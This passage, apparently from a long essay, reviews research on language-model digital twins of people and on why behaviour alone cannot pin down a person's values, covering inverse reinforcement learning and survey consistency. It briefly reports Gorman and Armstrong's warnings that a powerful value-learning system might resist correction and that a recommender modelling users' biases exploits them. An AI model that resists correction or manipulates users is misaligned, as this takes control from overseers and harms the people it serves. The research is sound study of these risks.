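The personal records clearly helped. With only demographics, the model did barely better than someone who gave the most common answer every time. With interviews and surveys, it got another 12 questions right in every 100. Its answers also became more specific to each person. For 200 of the participants, Park and colleagues compared the twins with a generic simulation that had no personal information. When the twins had the full record instead of only demographics, their agreement with the generic simulation fell from 75 to 64 per cent,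 and their agreement with the person rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

Most of this benefit came from surprisingly little material. When the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Bullet-point summaries did almost as well as full transcripts. This is encouraging for people who can't keep a diary for decades, but it may partly reflect the kind of question in the survey. In one of the researchers' examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work while knowing very little about what she values.

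The economic games were a harder test, because players had to decide how to divide real money or whether to trust someone with it. The personal records did not improve predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a twin of Nadia might describe her views on money and family well but fail to predict which contract she would sign.

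Some of the failure may be due to Claude rather than the records. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' records and answers. Using the same interviews and surveys as Claude, it predicted 75.2 per cent of survey answers, compared with Claude's 72.8 per cent, so Claude had missed some useful information in them. In the games, however, the trained model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

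### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built the public dataset *Twin-2K-500* for this kind of test. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personalities, abilities, economic preferences and other topics, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. They gave GPT-4.1-mini most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came from a pricing study and from experiments on reasoning and bias. Near misses earned partial credit. For example, if a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicted 6, the prediction was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833.

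The twins' average accuracy was 71.72 per cent. Participants who answered the same questions again two weeks later matched their earlier answers with 81.72 per cent accuracy, so the twins reached 87.67 per cent of the human figure. Random answers scored 59.17 per cent, which means the twins closed a little over half of the gap between random guessing and the participants' own consistency.

Some of the twins' mistakes concerned values. Toubia and colleagues asked participants to imagine a flu that kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of their twins. Psychologists call this omission bias and usually treat it as an error, but some people may sincerely believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one. For them, the twin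 would have replaced their moral view with the language model's.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then tested the twins on new material. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies and registered the 164 outcomes and the main performance measures in advance. The outcomes ranged from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation.

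| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which could easily be chance. Correlation gives a slightly better picture of what the record added. It measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that also gave higher answers. A model that gave everyone the same moderate answer could score well on accuracy, because most people are not far from the middle, but its correlation would be zero. The full record raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, so it helped to tell people apart. But that still accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between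 people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Other models have produced broadly similar results. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with six models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, and most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 well-known effects in human judgement. The paper reports refusal rates on the vaccine question for five of the models, none above 9.4 per cent.

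Kinzinger and Hartmann had better results using records collected for other purposes. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years, and tested them on 183 withheld questions. Gemma 4 achieved the highest accuracy, 78.8 per cent, and Qwen 3 the highest correlation, 0.590. Adding more information about each person helped, but with diminishing returns. The twins probably did better here partly because the withheld questions came from the same survey as the records. The survey covers subjects such as employment, family and household equipment, where one answer often predicts another, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about unfamiliar things.

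Everyday writing seems to be a much weaker source than questionnaires. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and asked them to complete a personality test as each author would. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not reliably help. The models did worst with people who had unusually strong or weak traits, often giving answers closer to the average. When given a person's trait scores directly, GPT-4 could turn them into fairly consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism, so at least some of the difficulty lay in inferring the traits from the posts. This supports Turchin's preference for asking people about themselves over passively collecting what they produce.

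No twin in these experiments had to make a decision on which the person's life would depend. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that accuracy on withheld answers does not even establish how much survey work a twin could replace. Acting for someone who has died or cannot be consulted is a far more demanding use.

### Turchin's model of himself

Turchin's more personal approach is the "sideload", a language model with a very long prompt about one person, which that person corrects until the answers sound right. His own prompt included several hundred rules and facts about himself, examples of his chats and a sample of his stream of thought. In 2024 he tried it with several models and got the best results from Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turchin hopes that a good sideload could be the core of a safe AI, because it would amount to a human with human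 values inside the machine.

He estimated that the sideload got 70 per cent of facts about his life right and captured 20 per cent of his "vibe", meaning his style and personality. He thought it had almost no ability to produce the kind of new insights he might have had. He also estimated that it held about 1,000 pages of his memories, out of a possible 10,000 he could have written down.

These estimates are one man's impressions of a model of himself, and none of them measures whether it shared his values. He tested facts with standard questions about his school, university and friends, but admits that he knew which questions to expect and had already written answers to them. He tested vibe by judging whether each reply sounded like him and by showing some samples to two friends. *Sideloading* mentions the risk that the person will start to learn from the chatbot, which would make his approval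 less informative the longer he worked on it. The model also tended to portray him as more vulgar and aggressive than he is, probably because it relied on stereotypes about men of his age and nationality.

In 2026 Turchin made a sideload of Igor Kiriluk, a Russian researcher who died in 2022 and so could not correct it. *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes the sideload, which runs on Claude and Gemini and draws on a 4,000-page archive of messages, scientific papers and his mother's memories. One close friend thought it captured his style, slang and interests very well. Others reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or their views on consciousness. Turchin says the archive lacks Kiriluk's "internal data" because he never kept a diary.

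Kiriluk's unfinished PhD also keeps coming up in the model's output. The living man might have finished it, abandoned it or stopped caring about it. But the archive records it as unfinished, and in the model this has become something like a permanent feature of his personality. This is an example of a record preserving an open question but not the person's ability to move on from it, although it is only one case and Turchin attributes such loops to immature software.

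### Dividing by a person's own consistency

If Nadia answers the same question differently two weeks apart, no fixed prediction can match both answers, so it seems unreasonable to expect perfect accuracy from her twin. Researchers therefore use normalized accuracy, which compares the twin's accuracy with Nadia's own consistency. A twin that matches her answers as well as she matches them herself scores 1.

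Whether this is a good standard depends on why she was inconsistent. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) attributes the statistical noise in people's self-descriptions to causes such as inattention, changing moods and misread questions. It finds that language models answer questions about the same psychological trait more consistently than people do, and interprets this as evidence that the models bypass the noise. On that view, a twin that is more consistent than the person could be a version of her without the noise. But if she was inconsistent because she hadn't made up her mind, the twin has opinions that she doesn't have.

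A retest cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose Nadia answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice and gives the same answer to 80 of them. She might have a settled view on all 100 but answer against it by mistake about 11 per cent of the time. Her two answers to a question agree if both match her view or both are mistakes, which has a probability of 0.887² + 0.113², or about 0.80. Alternatively, she might have a settled view on only 60 questions, which she always answers the same way, and answer the other 40 at random. She would then repeat all 60 settled answers and, on average, 20 of the random ones, for the same total of 80.

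A twin that knows every settled view she has would match about 89 of her original answers in the first case, for a normalized accuracy of 1.11. It can exceed her own consistency because both sets of her answers contain mistakes and the twin makes none. In the second case, the twin would match all 60 settled answers and, by luck, about 20 of the others, for a normalized accuracy of 1. It would appear to have reproduced her perfectly, even though it gave definite answers to 40 questions on which she has no opinion.

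The same thing happens with Nadia's job offers. She answers A half the time, so if she is asked twice, her answers agree half the time. A twin that always answers A also matches her half the time, as does one that always answers B. Both get a perfect normalized score, although they would accept different jobs for her.

Park and colleagues say that retests can vary because of measurement error, respondents' uncertainty, and real changes in what the survey measures. But they describe the retest as a benchmark for aleatory uncertainty, which means randomness that no further information would remove. That description does not fit someone like Carol, who was gradually coming to prefer job A. If an analyst knew how far her preference had shifted, he could predict her second answer better than he could from her first answer alone.

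The ratio is still useful to a polling company that wants to know whether a twin can replace a second interview, because it compares the twin with one. For preserving someone's values, it would be better to have the twin estimate the probability of each answer and penalise it for being confident when the person is not. Park and colleagues collected such probabilities for 200 participants. A twin that gave A and B equal chances would not attribute a false preference to Nadia, but it would give the same reply for Ines, who is indifferent.

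## Whether behaviour determines a utility function

The digital twins worked from partial records, so fuller records might have corrected some of their mistakes. Suppose instead that an analyst knows Nadia's whole policy and can predict everything she would do. He would learn nothing more by watching her, but he would still have to work out what she wants.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the policy alone cannot tell him. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores her actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense, biases and bad habits. Together they produce her policy π:

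π = p(R).

The analyst knows the policy π and wants the reward R, but he doesn't know the planner p. Suppose Nadia visits her father every Sunday and snaps at him when she is tired. Most people would take the visits as evidence that she loves him and the snapping as a lapse. But other combinations of planner and reward produce exactly the same behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Nadia |
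|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to visit her father and, when tired, wants to snap at him |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and does it anyway |
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

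The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so it would produce the same behaviour with any other reward in place of 0. This proves the theorem that, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

People sometimes have to choose between opposite accounts of what someone wants, so the anti-rational explanation is less far-fetched than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens, and be flattering him by letting him win. Her call fits both explanations, even though their rewards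 are exact opposites in this hand.

A Bayesian analyst faces the same problem. To calculate how probable Nadia's behaviour is under a given reward, he has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summing over planners p.

The factor P(p) is the probability he gave each planner before he saw any behaviour. Suppose he starts with no view about which job she prefers, but thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that she tends to pick what she wants and a 5 per cent chance that she tends to pick the opposite. If she then answers A 75 times in 100, he will be 95 per cent sure that she prefers A. After a million answers in the same proportion he will still be 95 per cent sure, because her answers are just as likely if she prefers B and tends to pick the opposite of what she wants.

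Hedging has limited value here. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the worst possible mistake about two jobs loses her 2 units of reward. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin will lose her 1 unit on average, whichever job she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever a machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its expected loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

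### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help to infer a utility function from behaviour. They measure the simplicity of something by K, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so no pair that yields π can be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. But anyone who has a program for π can build each pair in the table by adding a few lines. If c stands for a small number of binary digits, then

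- K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c for every pair that produces π;
- K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c for the three pairs in the table.

The three absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, with the planner reversed and the reward negated, which takes only a few more digits to write down.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of their values would have to quantify this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. A prior that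 halves an explanation's weight for each extra binary digit would make the sensible explanation about a million times less probable than an absurd one that was 20 digits shorter.

They present this last step as a conjecture. Critics object that the shortest program for Nadia's policy may itself be a sensible planner applied to a sensible reward. Each pair in the table would then have to include that program and add something to it, so the sensible pair would be the shortest. Critics also say that the same reasoning gives the wrong result in physics. A physicist could explain the history of the universe with no laws and a complete list of events, yet physicists who prefer simple theories don't settle on that explanation. Defenders reply that physicists want to predict events and could do so with unlimited data and computing power, whereas the analyst can already predict everything Nadia will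 do and still doesn't know what she wants.

The critics are right that nobody has shown the simplest explanation to be absurd. But even if they are right about the rest, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who maximises a utility function from someone who minimises its negative. A program that picks the option with the highest number is no longer than one that picks the option with the lowest. The shortest program might contain a table of numbers for Nadia's options and a rule for choosing between them, but we couldn't tell from it whether the numbers measure how much she wants each option or how much she dreads it.

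Other measures of simplicity don't obviously rule out the absurd pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of these pairs are still among the simplest when we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but someone could get around this requirement by using the indifferent planner for half of Nadia's situations and the rational one for the rest.

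Nadia's policy already includes everything she would say, so asking her about her values adds no information to it. If she says she wishes she hadn't snapped at her father, she may still have wanted to, because a rational planner with rewards for both snapping and expressing regret would say the same thing. To treat the remark as evidence about her values, the analyst has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. This assumption is usually reasonable, but he cannot infer it from the policy.

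### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that an engineer could try to build into a machine.

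Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of assumptions that could help a system infer values from behaviour. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a full list would be too complex to write by hand, so developers would have to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them. Until the developers finished, the system would be acting on the wrong values, and a powerful system might resist further changes.

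Gorman and Armstrong also see a danger in learning people's biases first and using them to work out what people want. They simulated a recommendation system that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Some features of the videos match what the user enjoys, and others, such as cliff-hangers, exploit the user's weaknesses. A system that knew both the user's preferences and weaknesses got them to finish 77 per cent of videos, but left them about 2.4 points a day worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got them to finish only 46 per cent, but left them about 3 points better off. The sizes of these effects depend on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but the example shows why it is risky to give a system with its own goals a detailed model of someone's mistakes. They advise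 learning values directly, which requires some source of information besides unexplained behaviour.

One possible source is the person's own thinking. Armstrong's later research agenda starts from "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons that someone makes within her mental picture of a situation, such as wishing she were rich rather than poor. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes how the analyst sorts these comparisons by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down into a utility function over whole histories of the world.

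One critic of the agenda said that he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. He therefore doubted that standard machine learning could extend his preference to every possible universe. Another critic argued that preferences exist only within a particular model of a person, so there are no "actual preferences" to check the result against. On that view, normative assumptions partly determine what the person's values are, and an analyst can at best model her as she would want to be modelled.

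### Strong preferences and steady choices

Even an analyst who assumes that people tend to choose what they want can't tell from their choices how much they want it. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, Nadia's choices determine only the product of her reliability β and the difference in utility between the two options. If she chooses A 75 per cent of the time, that product is 1.10.

| β | U(A) − U(B) | Interpretation |
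|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | She chooses very reliably and barely prefers A |
| 1 | 1.10 | She is moderately reliable and moderately prefers A |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | She chooses erratically and strongly prefers A |
| −1 | −1.10 | She tends to pick what she likes less, and prefers B |

All four rows predict the same choices. The last one is the anti-rational planner again, which analysts exclude by assuming that β is positive.

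If β is the same in all Nadia's choices, getting it wrong does little harm to decisions that concern only her. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a wrong β multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. A machine choosing a job for her would therefore make the same choice with any positive β, even if the jobs came with risks.

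The error matters when a decision involves more than one person. Suppose Nadia and her brother have to agree on a care home for their father. She picks home X 75 per cent of the time, and he picks home Y 90 per cent of the time. If β is 1 for both, their preferences have strengths of 1.10 and 2.20, so a machine that adds up utilities will choose Y. But their choices would also fit a β of 0.1 for Nadia, perhaps because she answered the questions at the end of long shifts. If that is her β and her brother's is still 1, her preference has a strength of 11.0 and the machine should choose X. Even with the right values of β, adding the utilities requires the assumption that a unit of utility means the same for both siblings.

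The same thing can happen with one person if β varies. Nadia might choose job A over job B 75 per cent of the time when she is calm, and one flat over another 60 per cent of the time when she is answering messages in traffic. If β is 1 throughout, the difference in utility is 1.10 between the jobs and 0.41 between the flats, so the job matters more to her. But if β falls to 0.1 in traffic, the difference between the flats is 4.05, and the flat matters more. An assistant with time to pursue only one of them needs to know which assumption about β is right.

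### Different rewards behind the same choices

Even when β is known exactly, some uncertainty about the reward remains. A reward is partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one. Skalse and Abate work out this set for the Boltzmann rule and show that the candidates in it differ in only two ways.

The first, potential shaping, concerns when a reward arrives. Suppose Nadia can take a course that leads to a better job a year later, and she gives next year's rewards a weight of 0.9. The course is unpleasant and costs her 6, but the job is worth 10. The total is −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3, so she tends to take the course. She would behave in the same way if she enjoyed the course, at a value of 3, and got nothing from the job. In general, an analyst can attach any number Φ to each situation and change the reward for moving from situation s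 to situation s′ as follows, where γ is the weight on the next period:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the added terms all cancel except the one at the start, which no choice can affect. In de Font-Reaulx's flu shot example, Miriam's behaviour may likewise not show why she wants the shot.

The second, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, concerns how reward is divided among the possible results of an action. Suppose Nadia can apply for a transfer that sends half of all applicants to Oslo and half to Leeds. Staying put is worth 3 to her and β is 1. She applies 73 per cent of the time, which puts the value of applying at 4. She might value each city at 4, or Oslo at 8 and Leeds at 0, since any two values that average 4 fit her behaviour.

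Neither ambiguity matters as long as the situation stays the same, because every reward that fits Nadia's choices then ranks all her possible policies in the same order. But suppose the firm starts sending nine in ten applicants to Leeds. Applying is still worth 4 if she values the cities equally, but only 0.8 if she cares about Oslo, so in that case she should stay where she is. Changing the weight given to the future can cause the same problem. If a machine plans with a weight of 0.5, the course and job together are worth −6 + 5 = −1 on the original account, so it should advise against the course. On the account in which she enjoys the course, the total is still 3.

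Skalse and Abate prove that after even a slight change in the odds or in the weight given to the future, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly may be as wrong as possible. For example, values of 1,000,004 for Oslo and −999,996 for Leeds average 4 at even odds, so they fit Nadia's choices. But if the chance of Leeds rises to 51 per cent, the value of applying falls to −19,996. An analyst could exclude such implausible numbers by limiting the size of rewards, but the limit would be another assumption about Nadia that didn't come from her choices.

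*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the changes to a reward that would leave the data the same with those that would not affect its intended use. Ambiguity is harmless if every change that leaves the data the same also makes no difference to the use. By this test, Nadia's record is good enough for an assistant that helps with the choices she already faces. An ambitious value learner would apply her reward in conditions very different from those that produced the record, where it could fail.

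### When the model of behaviour is wrong

So far the analyst has had the right model of how Nadia's choices depend on her reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models are wrong in most applications. For instance, an analyst may be mistaken about someone's options. If firm B had withdrawn its offer an hour before the woman signed for A, an analyst who didn't know this would take her signature as evidence that she preferred A to B.

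Skalse and Abate show that some errors are harmless if the analyst only needs to know which option is best in each situation. The Boltzmann rule then gives the right answer for anyone who sometimes takes every option and takes the best one most often. But it guarantees a correct ranking of all possible policies only if its sole error is the value of β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices gives no guarantee if it is wrong in any way.

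Errors about patience are especially damaging. In the course example, Nadia's choices show that the course and the job together are worth 3 to her. An analyst who knows that the job is worth 10 but wrongly thinks she gives next year a weight of 0.5 will solve x + 5 = 3 and conclude that the course is worth −2 to her, when its true value is −6. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, even a tiny error about a person's patience or the effects of their actions can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Analysts seldom know either exactly, and Evans and colleagues' work on temptation suggests that many people don't have a constant discount rate.

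Small errors in the observed behaviour can also have large effects. Ines is indifferent between her two jobs. If she answers A 51 times in 100, the fitted difference is +0.04, and if she answers A 49 times, it is −0.04. A machine that maximises the fitted function will accept A in the first case and B in the second. Skalse and Abate show that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness. They add that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they think few agents have. That is reassuring about someone's preferences as a whole, but an analyst who fits a function to a single close decision may well be dealing with such rewards.

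### What recent methods can recover

The most direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to watch the same person under different conditions. If Nadia applies for the transfer only 10 per cent of the time once nine applicants in ten go to Leeds, applying must now be worth about 0.8. The analyst then has two equations for the values of Oslo and Leeds:

- 0.5 × Oslo + 0.5 × Leeds = 4
- 0.1 × Oslo + 0.9 × Leeds = 0.8

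The only solution is 8 for Oslo and 0 for Leeds.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward. Its method first tries each available environment in turn, then chooses the one that should reveal most about what remains uncertain. In the paper's experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert behaves optimally apart from a known amount of noise. The error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this.

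Observing Nadia in more environments would not show whether she is pursuing what she wants. An anti-rational Nadia, who tries to minimise her utility and values Oslo at −8, Leeds at 0 and staying put at −3, would apply exactly as often under both sets of odds. Villin and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that the expert tries to maximise the reward.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards from several people who all make mistakes. For each person, the analyst sets a limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, and excludes every reward under which it falls further short. If someone takes job A and the analyst declares that this is at most 0.1 worse than the best choice, the analyst excludes any reward that puts job B 0.3 above A. Each additional person can only narrow the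 set of rewards that remain. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among the demonstrators, the set can shrink towards rewards that make the truly best behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to behaving that way. They also construct cases in which standard methods, based on noise or on ranking the demonstrators, keep a fixed error that their method avoids.

The method depends on the declared limits. To declare that snapping at her father lowers Nadia's reward by at most 0.1, the analyst must already know something about how bad it is by her own standards. A reward that is the same for every action also fits any set of demonstrations, because no action is worse than another under it, so the analyst needs a further rule to avoid choosing it. In engineering tasks, a designer may know roughly how skilled each operator is, but in matters of value, a limit on how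 badly someone is choosing is itself a normative assumption.

A third approach accepts the ambiguity and adopts a convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers a unique reward by fixing the scale of the noise at 1 and one reference value in each situation, such as 0 for doing nothing. The paper proves that an analyst who only wants to compare policies under unchanged conditions can skip the reference value and use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. If Nadia takes A 75 per cent of the time, A gets ln 0.75, or −0.29, and B gets ln 0.25, or −1.39. The gap is 1.10, as before. This reward is a noisy form of the table's rational explanation, since it gives higher value to whatever she does more often.

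Knowing someone's values is also not enough to predict what they will do in a new setting, because behaviour depends on beliefs too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI agent whose goal an observer can see. The example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two beliefs about how treatment, blood pressure and recovery are connected fit everything the system has done, but they would lead it to choose different treatments for the new patients.

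Bellot and colleagues calculate how far past behaviour narrows down the system's expectations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage it expects from one treatment over the other could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so an observer can't rule out either choice. In other cases, the range is narrow enough to rule out an option or even to identify the only one the system would choose. Similarly, an archivist's record that showed exactly how much Nadia cares about her father's health might still not show whether she would agree to an operation, if it left out what she believes about surgery.

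### When there is no function to recover

All these methods assume that a hidden reward function exists. Nadia, for example, values Oslo at 8 and Leeds at 0, but the analyst can't tell because other numbers fit her choices equally well. Observing her in more environments may help, as may a good assumption about her mistakes. If he assumes that she values the two cities equally, he is wrong, even if nothing in her record could show it.

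But no utility function describes her attitude to her two job offers, so an assumption that ranks A above B is neither right nor wrong. The identifiability theorems assume that such a function exists, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not. Skalse and Abate mention work showing that reward functions cannot express some natural preferences, but their own results measure how close an analyst can get to a true reward.

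The theorems are therefore not evidence that people have unsettled preferences. A complete, stable utility function would be just as hard to identify in someone with a few biases. For the same reason, solving the identification problem for such a person would not solve it for Nadia.

A good fit also doesn't show that the person had a utility function. When the researcher offered Nadia the improved job A+, no single set of utilities could reproduce her answers. But the logarithm rule reproduces them perfectly if the analyst lets the reward for a job depend on what else is on offer. A+ is then worth −0.01 when the alternative is A and −0.69 when it is B, although the job and salary are the same. These numbers predict her answers because they are a restatement of them. An analyst who requires each job to have one value, whatever the alternative, will find that the model fails, and he will learn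 more about Nadia from that failure than from the perfect fit.

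## What inconsistent answers reveal about unformed preferences

The analyst could learn from Nadia's answers because the researcher had asked her about a bonus as well as the two original jobs. Most datasets don't include an extra question like this. At best, they show that someone gave two different answers to the same question, which could happen for several reasons.

- She slipped. She has a preference, but she misread the question or clicked the wrong button.
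- She had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.
- She put an answer together on the spot from whatever came to mind, and different things came to mind the second time. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.
- She was still making up her mind, and had got further by the second time.

A utility function with a noise term is a good description of someone who has settled preferences but sometimes answers by mistake. It is a worse description of people who haven't yet formed a preference, although their answers can look much the same.

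### Three interviews with the same voters

Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960, asking many of the same policy questions each time. Many people changed their answers, and the political scientist Philip Converse used the third interview to investigate why. If people who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 had changed their minds, most should have kept their new view in 1960, whereas if they had no view, their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 ones. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the switchers' earlier answers barely helped predict their 1960 answers. Converse concluded that a minority of people had firm opinions on the question and the rest were in effect guessing.

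Suppose 40 of 100 voters have firm opinions and 60 guess. About 30 of the guessers will switch answers between the first two interviews, and half of those will switch again at the third. The other 70 voters give the same answer twice, but 30 of them are guessers who repeated themselves by chance. About 15 of the 70, or 21 per cent, will therefore switch at the third interview. This simple model fitted the answers to the question about power and housing well.

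This is good evidence that few of the switchers had lasting changes of mind, but much weaker evidence that they had no opinions. A voter who favours private business and says so 90 per cent of the time is as likely to answer "for" and then "against" as the other way round, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The same is true of anyone with any fixed probability of answering "for". People who switched towards private business should therefore be the same mixture as those who switched away from it, and the two groups should answer alike in 1960. Converse would have found the same lack of correlation whether the switchers were guessing or had real opinions that they expressed unreliably.

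Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes on policy. They argued that a person can hold an attitude and still vary somewhat in her answers. The inconsistent answers in these interviews could come from noise or from absent preferences.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

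Converse had three answers from each person, about two years apart. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected many more from each participant over a period of days. They showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as how many children depended on them, how many years they had been on the waiting list and how much they drank before diagnosis.

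Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that participants would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five.

Participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers least when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient, and more often when they had to trade several facts off against each other.

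As with Nadia's 100 yes-or-no questions, these averages cannot separate errors from guesses. Someone who guessed all ten times she saw a comparison would give her less common answer about 38 per cent of the time. The figure is below 50 because chance usually makes one answer more common than the other. An average of 20 per cent would therefore fit a group in which just over half guess and the rest never change their answer.

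Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just noise, because they were related to how hard the comparison was, how many facts the participant used and how long she deliberated. The relationship with difficulty is weaker evidence than it looks, because a defender of value learning would expect it too. Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty by fitting a model to the participant's other choices and calculating how close the two patients came to a tie, and under the Boltzmann choice rule people change their answers more often near a tie.

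### Simpler rules and shifting rules

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session to find out whether people had changed how they made decisions. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions matched less closely when the sessions were further apart, although the trend was modest. They also divided participants into four groups by how steady their answers and their models were.

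| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Used few facts, and relied more on the most important one over time |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Started with more facts, then narrowed them down |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Used the most facts, and changed how much weight each one had |

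They measured the complexity of a participant's reasoning by its entropy. If wₖ is fact k's share of the total influence on her choices, the entropy is

H = −Σ wₖ ln wₖ, summing over the eight facts.

The entropy of a participant's weights is 0 if she considers only one fact, and ln 8, or about 2.08, if all eight matter equally. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with steady answers, which is how the researchers identified simplified reasoning. In the group with unsteady answers and shifting models, entropy stayed high while the weights kept changing. These participants may have treated each case separately or answered more randomly.

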